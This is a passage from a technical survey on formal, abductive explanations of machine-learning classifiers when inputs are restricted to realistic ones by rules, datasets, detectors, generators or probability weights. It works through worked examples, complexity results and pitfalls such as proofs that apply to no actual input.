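Ranges don't help if the classifier accepts inputs for more than one reason. Suppose it admits anyone with a degree in mathematics or physics, and a research programme takes only people with one of those degrees. For a mathematician in the programme, {mathematics} and {programme} are both constrained explanations. The programme also includes physicists without a degree in mathematics, whom {mathematics} doesn't cover. So {programme} is still a coverage-based explanation, although the classifier doesn't use that feature.

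Perfect proxies are even harder to handle. If a college admitted every woman in the population and no men, {sex} and {college} would have the same coverage. The minimal form would keep both explanations, while the preferred form would keep only one, and its definition doesn't require that to be the one the classifier uses. Keeping only one is meant to reduce clutter, but it could remove the only explanation that reveals the discrimination.

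### A win for X without any X

Gorji and Rubin's second case study shows how much an explanation can describe the subject matter instead of the classifier. They trained a decision tree on a dataset of finished tic-tac-toe games, in which X always moves first, to predict whether X has three in a row. Each of the nine squares has two yes-or-no features, one for an O and one for an X. The tree was right for 93 percent of the test boards. They then explained its output for a board with X in the whole top row and O in the bottom two corners. They number the squares from 0 at the top left to 8 at the bottom right.

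Without constraints there are eight explanations. Four of them include the winning row and some items stating that a mark is absent, as in "an X and no O in square 0". These four have six or seven items each. Adding the constraint that no square holds both marks replaces them with a single explanation of four items: an X in squares 0, 1 and 2, and no O in square 7. The last item is a peculiarity of the tree, since three X's in a row win whatever square 7 contains.

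Gorji and Rubin then added the rules of play and got an explanation that doesn't mention an X, namely that squares 4, 5 and 7 are blank and square 8 holds an O. They read it as reasoning that O has moved only twice and can't have won, and that the game can't be a draw because some squares are still blank, so X must have won.

This argument assumes that the game is over, but the stated constraint requires only that no square holds two marks and that X has made as many moves as O or one more. A board with one X in square 0 and one O in square 8 satisfies the constraint and fits the explanation, and nobody has won. By direct count, 75 boards satisfy the constraint and the explanation, and X has three in a row on six of them. If the constraint is exactly as stated, the explanation guarantees that the tree outputs "X has won" for all 75, so the tree is wrong about 69 of them.

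One of the ordinary explanations, "no O in squares 0, 2, 4 or 7", shows that the tree does make such mistakes. It is sufficient over the full feature space, so the tree classifies every board that fits it as a win for X, including the board with two marks and an empty board. The tree was trained only on finished games, where a lack of O's in those squares presumably goes with a win for X, and it did not need to check for three X's.

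If we add the condition that the game is over, only four boards fit the explanation, and X has won on all of them. Gorji and Rubin's reading is then correct, but it is a fact about tic-tac-toe rather than the classifier. The same four conditions would be sufficient for any classifier that gets those four boards right, whether it looks for rows of X's, counts O's or has memorised the answers.

### The function or its behaviour in the world

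These cases come from a disagreement about whether an explanation should describe the whole function that the classifier computes, including its outputs for impossible inputs, or only how the classifier behaves on inputs that can occur.

Gorji and Rubin side with behaviour, since their requirement D2 makes explanations independent of the outputs for impossible inputs. There are good arguments for their position. Those outputs affect nobody, and they can depend on accidents of training or on how a programmer phrased a rule, as in Alice's case. An explanation can also be clearer when it names a feature the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier admits anyone who has passed ten particular courses, and a diploma requires all ten. "You have the diploma" is easier to understand than a list of ten courses. Cooper and Amgoud's remedy would discard the diploma explanation if some people have passed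 the courses without getting the diploma.

The case for describing the function is strongest when someone wants to know which features the classifier uses. If sex and college always went together, a classifier that reads sex and one that reads the college would give the same output for every permitted applicant. D2 would then require them to have the same explanations, so no definition that satisfies D2 can tell them apart, however it chooses among explanations. Only their outputs for applicants who can't exist would show which feature each one uses.

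In an extreme case, an explanation gives no information about which features matter. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, study explanations that select a part of the input, such as a piece of a molecule or a text. They prove that if no selectable part fits two inputs with different classes, every explanation is sufficient. A very strict constraint can create this situation for tabular data. If the only permitted inputs are "all features 1" and "all features 0", and they have different classes, then any single feature explains either decision.

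Researchers have had a similar debate about Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. To calculate them, one reveals the features of an input one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all orders. The expected output depends on how one fills in the features that are still hidden. One can draw the hidden features independently of the revealed ones, which produces impossible inputs, or conditionally on them, which doesn't.

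Suppose the hiring classifier's three possible kinds of applicant are equally common, so that it rejects two thirds of them. For a woman from the women's college, the values have to account for the rise in the rejection rate from 2/3 to 1.

| Hidden features | Value for sex | Value for college |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn independently | 1/3 | 0 |
| Drawn conditionally | 1/6 | 1/6 |

With conditional draws, the college reveals that the applicant is a woman, so it gets half the credit for the decision even though the classifier does not use it. This is the numerical counterpart of the superfluous explanation {college}.

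Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between independent and conditional draws depends on the application. In credit scoring, where people want to know what the model responds to, they favour independent draws. In biology, where researchers use a model to find genes related to an outcome, they favour conditional ones. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional draws more generally, arguing in part that independent draws can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes.

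Their argument applies to a classifier that reads only the college and rejects applicants from the women's college. The value for sex is 0 with independent draws but 1/12 with conditional draws, where knowing that an applicant is a woman makes rejection more likely. Formal explanations can't capture this weaker connection. Being a woman doesn't guarantee rejection, so {college} is the only explanation for a rejected applicant, with or without the constraint. The explanation's coverage does reveal the problem, since everyone it covers is a woman. Reporting whom an explanation covers, along with the features it lists, would therefore be useful on either view.

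An auditor needs the full feature space to find out whether a classifier uses sex, but possible people are enough to find out whom its decisions affect.

To get the shorter explanations without the unused features, one can run the deletion loop twice, first over the full feature space and then, with the constraint, on the features that remain. An ordinary abductive explanation never contains a feature that the classifier ignores, because dropping such a feature can't affect sufficiency. The second pass only removes features, so it can't introduce one. Whatever order the features are tested in, the procedure gives {sex} for the rejected applicant, {result} for the exam candidate and {mathematics} for the mathematician, with at most twice as many queries. It may miss the shortest constrained explanation, such as the diploma. It also doesn't fully solve the case of the two-feature network, which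 uses x₂ on impossible inputs. The first pass returns {x₁, x₂}, and if the second pass tests x₁ first, it ends with {x₂}.

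## Detectors and generative models as descriptions of realistic inputs

People can write a rule such as "husbands are married" because each column of a census table has its own meaning, but a single pixel doesn't, so nobody can write rules that separate photographs from noise. The dataset doesn't make a good constraint for images either. If an explanation keeps a few dozen pixels at their exact values, probably no other image in the data matches all of them, and a sample-based proof covers only the image being explained. A program therefore has to learn the constraint for images from examples.

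### A detector as the constraint

The most direct approach is to train a second model, a detector π, that outputs 1 for inputs like those in the data and 0 for all others. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, put the detector where a written constraint would go. For an input v with class c, a set S is sufficient with respect to π if

for all x in F: if π(x) = 1 and xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then κ(x) = c.

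This is the earlier definition with π in place of φ, so the deletion loop and the hitting-set duality still work, and superfluous explanations can still appear. The input v must again be permitted. Detectors reject some real images, so a program should check that v is permitted before starting the loop.

Amir and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that classifies small images as "0" or "1". When a program tests a set of pixels over the full feature space, the free pixels can form part of a cat or another digit. The tree may output "1" for such an image, which forces more pixels into the explanation of a "0". To exclude these images, the detector has to recognise every possible picture of a 0 or a 1. This is harder than telling the two apart and may take a deep neural network, even though a tree is enough for the classification.

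The detector makes it harder to test a set S. On the tree alone, a program visits each leaf with the output "1" and checks whether the path to it conflicts with the pixels in S. A leaf without a conflict gives a counterexample, so the test is fast. With the detector, such a leaf gives a counterexample only if the network accepts some image that agrees with S and reaches that leaf. Checking this is an NP-hard problem of the kind that verifiers solve.

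Amir and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of explanation types, explaining a classifier with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector by itself. Their proof encodes a hard problem in the detector. To explain a network g on the input v, they build a trivial classifier that outputs 1 for v and 0 for everything else, and a detector that accepts v and every input that g classifies differently from v. A completion is then a permitted counterexample exactly when g classifies it differently from v, so the trivial classifier has the same sufficient sets as g. A fast program for explaining trivial classifiers with network detectors would therefore explain any network.

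There is also an upper limit. If the classifier or the detector is a neural network, the combined problem is in the same complexity class as explaining a network alone. Adding a detector to a network therefore makes each query bigger without moving the problem into a harder class. Simple classifiers lose much more:

| Task | Decision tree | Tree, network detector | Linear classifier | Linear classifier, network detector |
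|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest contrastive explanation | fast | NP-complete | fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | fast | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Number of completions with another class | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Σ₂ᴾ contains problems of the form "there is an x such that for every y...". Its complement class, Π₂ᴾ, contains the check for coverage-based explanations. #P-complete problems are as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The difficulty increases most for linear classifiers, where finding a smallest sufficient set goes from easy to the second level of the hierarchy. These are worst-case results, and a particular detector may be much easier to handle.

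### One model for both jobs

If the classifier and the detector are models of the same kind, it may be possible to merge them into a single model of the implication "π(x) = 1 implies κ(x) = c", which ordinary explanation software can then explain. Amir and colleagues call a class of models self-aligned if a program can always merge them this way in polynomial time, and they prove that any class that can express "and" and "implies" is self-aligned.

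A detector and a classifier that are both decision trees can be combined into one tree by replacing each accepting leaf of the detector with a copy of the classifier's tree and making each rejecting leaf output 1. A detector with 50 leaves and a classifier with 40 give a tree with at most 2,000 leaves. If both are neural networks, they can run side by side on the same input, with a few more neurons to combine their outputs.

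Amir and colleagues state the result for free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees by letting branches merge. The result can't hold for these diagrams unless P = NP, because two of them may test the features in different orders, and deciding whether two such diagrams accept a common input is NP-complete.

A single linear classifier can't play both roles, again unless P = NP. Suppose five yes-or-no features have weights 14, 23, 31, 37 and 46, and all are 0 in the input. The classifier outputs 1 if the weights of the features set to 1 add up to at least 69. The detector, also linear, accepts an input if the same sum is at most 69. Without the detector, one can change the output by setting the heaviest features to 1 first, here 46 and 37. The detector rejects that input because the sum is 83. A counterexample that the detector accepts must have a sum of exactly 69, which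 only 23 and 46 give.

Amir and colleagues use the subset-sum problem in their proof, a classic NP-complete problem that involves finding numbers that add up to a given total. In this example, even checking whether the empty set is sufficient means solving a subset-sum problem. A linear classifier is one of the easiest models to explain on its own, but not when it is combined with a linear detector.

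### Searching over a generator's codes

A generator G describes realistic inputs by producing them. It turns a code z, perhaps a list of 20 numbers, into a full image G(z), and the permitted inputs are all the images that it can produce from codes in a given range. To test a set S, the solver looks for numbers that satisfy five groups of conditions:

1. Every number in the code z stays within its range.
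2. The image is the one the generator computes from the code: x = G(z).
3. Every pixel in S keeps its observed value: xᵢ = vᵢ.
4. The scores are the ones the classifier computes from x.
5. Some class other than c scores at least as high as c.

A solution is a completion that the generator can produce and that the classifier assigns to another class. If no solution exists, S is sufficient for every image in the generator's range. The solver treats the generator and the classifier as one deep network whose input is z, and the pixels in S become constraints on a middle layer.

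For example, the two-feature network from the section on solver queries has the score x₁ − 0.2 − 2·max(0, x₂ − x₁) and outputs class 1 if the score is positive. Suppose x₂ is always close to two thirds of x₁ in the data, and a generator has learned G(z) = (z, 2z/3) for z between 0 and 1. The input (0.6, 0.4) is G(0.6). Fixing x₁ at 0.6 forces z to be 0.6, so the only completion is the input itself, and {x₁} is an explanation. {x₂} is also an explanation, by the same argument.

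### Inputs that the generator can't reproduce

The generator can come close to the real input (0.6, 0.45) but can't produce it exactly. Fixing x₁ requires z = 0.6, and fixing x₂ requires z = 0.675. No code satisfies both, so the solver reports that there is no solution, which normally counts as a proof that the class can't change. But the solver would report the same result when checking whether the input must belong to the other class. Both proofs are vacuous because no completion exists.

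This is the normal case for images. Each fixed pixel adds an equation that the code has to satisfy. If the code has 20 numbers, 21 pixels of a real image will usually rule out every code, so the deletion loop will usually end with at most 21 pixels, whatever the classifier computes. Many image generators end in a sigmoid, whose output is always strictly between 0 and 1, while the black background of a scanned digit often has the value 0. In exact arithmetic, no code can produce such a background pixel, so that pixel alone would count as an explanation for any class.

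One remedy for an inexact generator is to allow a tolerance around its outputs. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses a generator as a model of a camera and assumes only that every real image is within a distance ε of some generated one. For explanations, the permitted inputs would be all x within ε of some G(z), and the solver would search for x and z together.

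With a tolerance of 0.05 per feature, the toy generator covers (0.6, 0.45). Fixing x₁ at 0.6 leaves z between 0.55 and 0.65 and x₂ between about 0.32 and 0.48. The score is 0.4 throughout, so {x₁} is a genuine explanation. However, every free pixel can now move by ε independently of the others, so the proof must again cover images with faint, unnatural noise, which is known to fool image classifiers.

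Another remedy is to explain the nearest image the generator can produce. The query then always has a completion, but the proof is about a different image, which the classifier may put in another class.

### Verification with generators since 2020

The techniques for solving such queries come from research on robustness and safety, where the question is whether an output stays acceptable for every code in a range, with no pixels held fixed.

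In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encoded a photograph of a head and its mirror image, so that points on the line between the two codes gave views of the head from intermediate angles. To certify a classifier, such as one for baldness, they checked whether its output stayed the same along the whole line.

Standard verifiers fail at this because they enclose the generated images in a convex set, which contains every average of its members. The pixel-by-pixel average of two opposite views is a double image that the generator would never produce. Mirman and colleagues therefore follow the line through the network as a chain of short segments. Each ReLU can break segments in two, so their program merges small neighbouring segments into boxes to limit the number of pieces. It handled networks with nearly 100,000 neurons and can also calculate guaranteed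 bounds on the fraction of the line that gets a particular output.

Also in 2020, *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) proposed learning the possible changes to an image, such as a change in lighting, from pairs of original and altered images. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, built on this with a generator that takes the original image x as a second input. The permitted variants of x are

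S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ},

where two networks, μ and σ, compute the centre and spread of the codes that suit x, and δ limits how far z may go. They joined the generator to the classifier and searched over z, as in the five-part query above but without the third condition.

Wu and colleagues' main technical problem was the sigmoid at the end of the generator, which a solver can't split into linear cases as it does a ReLU. They first replace the curve with a region between straight lines. The solver may then return a solution that lies in this region but not on the curve. If so, the program tightens the region around that one false solution and tries again, which avoids splitting the whole curve into many pieces. They tested the method on changes of scale, brightness, contrast and blur in handwritten digits, and on brightness and fog in small photographs. When the proof fails,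 the generator provides a picture of the counterexample, which a list of logical rules can't do. A person can then judge whether the classifier made a mistake or the generator produced a bad image.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) again uses lines in the space of codes. It first retrains the generator slightly so that independent directions correspond to different visible changes. A line in one of these directions then contains every degree of one change, and existing verifiers can process the resulting images.

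More recent work mostly concerns controllers that act on camera images. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark with generators that produce road scenes from a code that includes the distance to a vehicle ahead. A verifier had to prove that a second network would estimate this distance roughly correctly from the generated image. The images were 32 or 64 pixels wide, and the distance and the other numbers in the code could vary only within small ranges.

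*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) requires the controller to respond in the same way to the generator's images and the camera's, but the images need not match pixel by pixel. This weaker requirement would help less with explanations, because the query compares individual pixels with their observed values.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a generator designed for verifiers. Its latent code consists of physical quantities such as lighting, each with its own range, so a person can see which conditions a proof covers. The generator uses almost only operations that verifiers handle well, and it reproduced unseen images more faithfully than older generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

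Their verification procedure also improved on earlier ones. On an emergency-braking task with an older generator of grey-scale images, it decided all the possible starting states, while the best previous verifier had left 38 percent undecided. With the new generator and colour images, for which nobody had reported results, it decided more than 80 percent. Simulating random starting states and codes found most of the failures, so those needed no proof. An explainer could likewise try random codes before calling the solver.

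These tools are harder to use for explanations than for robustness. A robustness query can restrict the code to a small range around one image, but an explanation has to hold for every code whose generated image matches the fixed pixels. When the deletion loop has freed most of the pixels, those codes can account for a large part of the generator's output.

### Prototypes instead of pixels

Even a valid set of pixels is hard for a person to interpret, so some researchers fix quantities that the network computes internally. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are internal representations of parts of training images. The network computes each prototype's highest similarity to any part of the image, called the prototype's activation, and scores each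 class with a weighted sum of the activations.

Their example is a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The labels are only there to help the reader.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
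| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

"Emperor" scores 47 and "royal" 115, so the network outputs "royal". Networks of this type usually explain a decision by listing the prototypes with the highest activations. If the list contains only the royal's beak, with an activation of 8, we know only that the other activations are at most 8. An image with activations of 6 for the emperor's beak and 7 for the neck patch fits this explanation, but "emperor" then scores 137 and "royal" 115, so the network outputs "emperor".

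Adding the next prototype, the neck patch, which has an activation of 3, makes the explanation sufficient. The remaining activations can now be at most 3, and even in the worst case "royal" scores higher, 95 to 81. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species and belongs in the explanation only because it limits all the activations below it.

This check doesn't require a solver, because the scores are linear in the activations and the program can use the worst end of each range, as FAME does for pixels. Soria and colleagues also have a version that fixes the distance between a particular part of the image and a particular prototype. By the triangle inequality, one fixed distance limits many others. If the part is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, then the part's distance from B must be between 4 and 6.

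The explanations are often very large. The table gives their average sizes. For the method that lists the highest activations, size is the number of prototypes. For the method based on distances, it is the number of pairs of an image part and a prototype.

| Dataset | Prototypes, all predictions | Pairs, correct predictions | Pairs, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 41 | 7 | 19 |
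| Oxford Pet | 78 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 25 | 992 | 31,634 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 239 | 671 | 98,000 |

For wrong predictions on the bird dataset, the explanation contained every pair. Of the seven datasets, only handwritten digits needed fewer than ten prototypes in the average explanation. Soria and colleagues conclude that the usual list of the ten most active prototypes rarely guarantees the decision.

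The triangle inequality excludes some impossible inputs from these explanations, such as an image part that is very close to two prototypes that are far apart. Like the threshold rules for decision trees, it follows from how the features are built. But the definition covers every image in the feature space, including noise. The proof covers even more, because it allows any combination of activations within the calculated ranges, even if no image produces that combination. Restricting the inputs to realistic images might therefore shorten the explanations considerably, although Soria and colleagues did not test this.

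### Concepts instead of pixels

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) explains decisions in words such as "harbour" or "forest". A vision network turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the last part of the network predicts the class from it. The researchers represent each concept as a direction in the space of embeddings. They get these directions by feeding sentences about each concept to CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. They can then erase a concept by setting the embedding's component in that direction to zero.

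A set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whichever of the other concepts are erased. For an explanation of two concepts from a vocabulary of 300, there are 2²⁹⁸ combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. They then only need to erase all the other concepts at once and run the last part of the network once. They support the assumption with experiments but don't prove it for the networks they explain, so the explanations are formal only if it holds.

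The results can show what a network relies on. In one case, "harbour" alone was sufficient for the prediction "ship", so the network could recognise the ship from its surroundings. But for satellite images of lakes that a network mistook for pasture, one combination of methods found more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image on average. Canizales and colleagues therefore count which explanations recur across many images.

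This approach replaces unrealistic images with embeddings that may be just as unrealistic. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and two related concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (1, 0.5) contains both concepts with strength 1. Canizales and colleagues propose an erasure method that removes one concept while preserving the strength of the others. Erasing the first concept must then give (0, 1.25). Because the two concepts overlap, the method has to compensate by raising the second number from 0.5 to 1.25, which is perhaps higher than in the embedding of any real image.

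Another erasure method, SpLiCE, first rebuilds the embedding from a small number of concepts. For one type of network, this often changed the prediction before anything was erased, so not even the full set of concepts was sufficient. Poor reconstruction is also the problem with a generator that can't reproduce the input, but there it makes too many sets count as sufficient rather than none. Canizales and colleagues stopped using SpLiCE for those networks and explained only images for which the full set was sufficient.

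*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also uses both concepts and generators, and tests classifiers that predict a class from a list of concepts. It adds random noise to a generator's code, or flips concepts at random, and certifies how large a change the prediction can withstand. The certificates use randomized smoothing, so they apply to a modified classifier that predicts by a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

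### Weighting completions by probability

A constraint either admits a completion or excludes it. Another option is to admit all completions but give them weights. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, study explanations that have to hold only for a large enough share of the completions. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, a set S is δ-sufficient if

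Pr(κ(x) = c, given that xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S) ≥ δ.

In one of their examples, a tree with three yes-or-no features outputs 1 if x₁ is 1 and, in addition, x₂ is 0 or x₃ is 1. The input is (1, 1, 1). If all completions are equally likely, the probability that the output stays 1 is:

| Fixed features | Probability |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| x₁ | 3/4 |
| x₂ | 1/4 |
| x₃ | 1/2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1/2 |
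| x₁ and x₃ | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1/2 |

The ordinary explanation is {x₁, x₃}. If a probability of 3/4 is enough, {x₁} is also an explanation. It is shorter because it may be wrong for a quarter of the inputs it covers.

Weighting all completions equally doesn't solve the problem of impossible inputs, because an impossible completion counts as much as a real one. It can even make the problem worse when most completions are impossible. If an explanation leaves the twelve month columns free, 99.7 percent of the ways to fill them in don't represent a month, and the classifier's outputs for those largely determine whether the explanation reaches the threshold.

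Drawing each feature separately according to its real frequency still produces impossible inputs, as it does for Shapley values. If half of a population is male and 2 percent is pregnant, then 1 percent of the completions drawn this way are pregnant men.

To give impossible inputs no weight, the probabilities must describe how features occur together. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses a definition that allows any distribution over inputs. The choice matters a lot for the employer from the previous section, who rejects all women. If we fix only the college of the applicant from the women's college, the probability of rejection is 1/2 under equal weights, because the impossible man from that college counts as much as the woman. If the distribution gives him probability zero, the probability of rejection is 1, and the college becomes a misleading explanation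 again. Realistic weights thus bring back the superfluous explanations that a true constraint can produce.

For features with finitely many values, the earlier definitions are special cases with δ = 1. A set is then sufficient if every completion with positive probability has class c, which makes the set a constrained explanation. If the distribution is over the rows of a dataset, the set is a sample-based explanation.

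With δ below 1, an explanation allows a few exceptions, which may be impossible completions that nobody has identified or, just as easily, real people. With a threshold of 95 percent, the classifier may give a different output for up to 5 percent of the people the explanation covers, and those exceptions could all belong to the same small group.

### Why the deletion loop fails

The deletion loop assumes that removing a feature from an insufficient set never makes the set sufficient. This can fail when sufficiency is defined by a probability, because fixing another feature can lower that probability. In the table above, fixing x₂ lowers it from 3/8 to 1/4.

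In another example from Arenas and colleagues, this makes the loop return the longest possible explanation even though the shortest possible one is valid. A classifier with three yes-or-no features outputs 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. The input is again (1, 1, 1), and the threshold is 5/8. With all three features fixed, the probability is 1. Freeing any one of them lowers it to 1/2, so the loop keeps all three and stops. But with no features fixed, five of the eight inputs have output 1, so the empty set reaches the threshold.

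Arenas and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal δ-sufficient set for every decision tree and threshold, even with equal weights. When δ = 1, the deletion loop finds one in polynomial time. The problem can also be solved in polynomial time for some kinds of trees, such as those in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0.

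With a dataset as the distribution, testing a single set is again easy, but the search is still hard. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a minimal set for neural networks and tree ensembles. Bassan and colleagues showed in their 2025 work on self-explaining networks that finding the smallest set is NPᴾᴾ-hard for ReLU networks, which means it is at least as hard as any problem that combines an NP search with questions about whether most possible completions have some property.

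The loop does work for the related problem of finding which features determine the whole classifier's output on average over all inputs. The average is the chance that two random inputs with the same values for the fixed features also have the same class, and fixing more features never lowers it. In the last example it rises from 0.53 with no fixed features to 0.56 with one, 0.63 with two and 1 with all three. With a dataset as the distribution, Bassan, Huang and Katz can find a minimal set of this kind in polynomial time for any model whose outputs are fast to compute. But such a set describes the classifier's general behaviour and gives no guarantee about an individual decision.

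### Training the classifier on unrealistic completions

Another option is to keep the unrealistic completions and change how the classifier handles them. Bassan and colleagues (2025) train a network to output a class together with a set of features that should be sufficient for that class. During training, the program keeps those features, replaces the others and runs the network again on the mixed input. It penalises the network for changing the class and for choosing a large set. For strict sufficiency, an attack algorithm searches for replacement values that change the class.

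Training therefore includes many mixed inputs, so the network's outputs for them should be less erratic. This makes it less important to exclude such inputs from the explanation. But an attack that fails to change the class doesn't prove that no completion can change it, so a verifier would still have to check the sets that the network returns.

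## What the guarantee depends on once constraints are added

An abductive explanation over the full feature space depends on the classifier and the domain declared for each feature. A constrained explanation also depends on the constraint, whether it is a list of rules, a dataset, a detector or a generator. The solver proves only that the classifier gives the same class to the explained input and to every input that matches the explanation and satisfies the constraint.

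The classifier may assign any class to an input that matches the explanation but violates the constraint. Gorji and Rubin assume that such inputs never occur, which the proof doesn't show. They take constraints to be "hard", meaning that no input in any data will violate them.

Soria and colleagues describe an explanation as a precondition that guarantees a postcondition. These terms come from program verification, where one proves that if a program's inputs have one property, its result has another. The constraint is a second precondition, but the user may not see it, because the explainer outputs a list of features. In the census example, the list is {relationship, sex}, but the full guarantee is that the classifier predicts an income under 50k for every man outside a family, provided that men outside a family are always separated.

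Some methods make the condition explicit. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studies how well an image classifier resists one particular mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign. Wang and colleagues prove that if certain pixels change by at most ε and the rest stay the same, the score of the wrong class can't overtake that of the right one. The user chooses ε and the wrong class, so anyone can check whether the guarantee applies to another image. Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they summarise it as the original classification persisting, because the condition they tested compares only two classes and a third could still score highest.

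### Admitting too much and admitting too little

Permitting too many inputs at worst makes an explanation longer, but if the constraint excludes real inputs, the explanation can be false for them even though the proof is still valid.

The census rule "a man outside a family is separated" permits an impossible input, a man whose relationship is "wife", and excludes real ones, men outside a family who are married or have never married. Among the excluded men, only the married ones make the explanation {relationship, sex} false, because the classifier puts only them in the other class. So excluding real inputs makes an explanation false only if some of those inputs match the explanation and the classifier puts them in a different class.

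*Spec-Harness* (2026), which evaluates specifications for ordinary programs, scores a precondition separately on the share of valid inputs it admits and the share of invalid inputs it excludes. A specification that rules out difficult valid inputs gets a lower first score. Invalid inputs are found by running a reference program and keeping the inputs on which it fails. This test doesn't work for classifiers, because a classifier doesn't crash when it reads an impossible record. But one can still use held-out data to measure how many real inputs a constraint excludes, and this is the error that matters more.

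Conditions on inputs seem to get less scrutiny than the rest of a specification. For *AuXSpec* (2026), experts reviewed program specifications written by AI models and found ten errors, all in the condition on inputs. Each faulty condition allowed something that the problem ruled out, such as a number outside the permitted range. These errors were the safer kind because the specifications were still correct for every input that the problem allowed. The paper suggests that the errors may have occurred because the acceptance criteria barely checked the clauses that restrict the input.

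### Two thousand rules at 99.1 percent accuracy

Mined rules can easily exclude real inputs. Yu and colleagues extracted about 2,000 rules per dataset, and the average rule held for about 99 percent of held-out rows. They accept that nobody can guarantee such rules hold across the whole feature space, and suggest dropping those that do badly on validation data.

For example, suppose a constraint consists of 2,000 rules and each rule is broken by 0.9 percent of real inputs. An input then breaks 2,000 × 0.009 = 18 rules on average. Breaking any rule breaks the constraint, so the share of inputs that break the constraint depends on how the violations are spread across inputs.

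| Spread of the violations | Inputs that break the constraint |
|---|---|
| The same inputs break all 2,000 rules | 0.9% |
| Each input that breaks any rule breaks 100 | 18% |
| Violations of different rules are independent | all but about one in 70 million |
| Every input breaks exactly 18 rules | 100% |

The rules are unlikely to be independent, since many involve the same features, but their average individual accuracy is compatible with every line of the table. Finding the real figure requires counting the held-out rows that satisfy all the rules, which takes a single pass through the data.

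A particular explanation usually needs only a few of the rules, but even one rule's overall accuracy can mislead readers about how many people the guarantee covers. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people match an explanation that relies on one rule, and 90 of the 10,000 break that rule. The rule is 99.1 percent accurate, but the guarantee excludes anyone who breaks it, so it could exclude anywhere from none to 45 percent of the 200 people to whom the explanation seems to apply.

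A rule can also look accurate because few people meet its condition. If 1 percent of all people meet the condition and 0.9 percent of all people break the rule, the rule is 99.1 percent accurate but wrong for nine in ten of those who meet its condition.

A statistical certificate can have the same weakness. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) derives specifications for neural networks from labelled data. Each specification gives a box, defined by a range for every input feature, and the range of outputs expected inside it. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound a specification's true accuracy. With N rows and 95 percent confidence, the true accuracy is at most √(ln 20 / (2N)) below the measured one. For 50,000 rows this margin is about 0.55 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 97 percent certifies a true accuracy of at least 96.45 percent.

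But rows outside the box count as correct. If only 0.5 percent of inputs fall inside it, accuracy is at least 99.5 percent even when every output in the box is wrong, so the certificate gives no information about the outputs there. The inequality also requires the specification to be fixed before anyone looks at the rows, but Jin and colleagues apply it to the same rows they used to build the boxes. They also measure accuracy and coverage on separate data.

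Testing a rule only on the held-out rows that match the explanation is more informative. In the example, 200 of 10,000 rows match. If none of them break the rule, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of matching inputs do, since 0.985²⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This holds only if the rows come from the population the classifier will serve.

With those 200 rows, one could also skip the rule and the proof, run the classifier on each row and count how many get a different class. The proof helps because it replaces a question about the classifier with one about the subject matter, which someone may be able to answer without a sample. For example, the people who designed the census form know whether a separated man can be listed as a husband. But if a rule's only support is that the data contain no exception, the explanation is about as statistical as the count.

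### Proofs that cover no one, or everyone

The definitions of Gorji and Rubin and of Cooper and Amgoud require the explained input to satisfy the constraint. A program has to enforce this, because the solver will answer the queries even when the input violates the constraint.

The decision list puts a never-married man outside a family under 50k, but the rule "a man outside a family is separated" excludes him. The deletion loop, run in the same order as before, returns {relationship, sex}. The final proof covers only separated men, so it doesn't apply to him. The solver would also certify {status, relationship} as sufficient for the opposite output, "at least 50k", because the only never-married people outside a family that the rule permits are women, and the decision list gives all of them that output.

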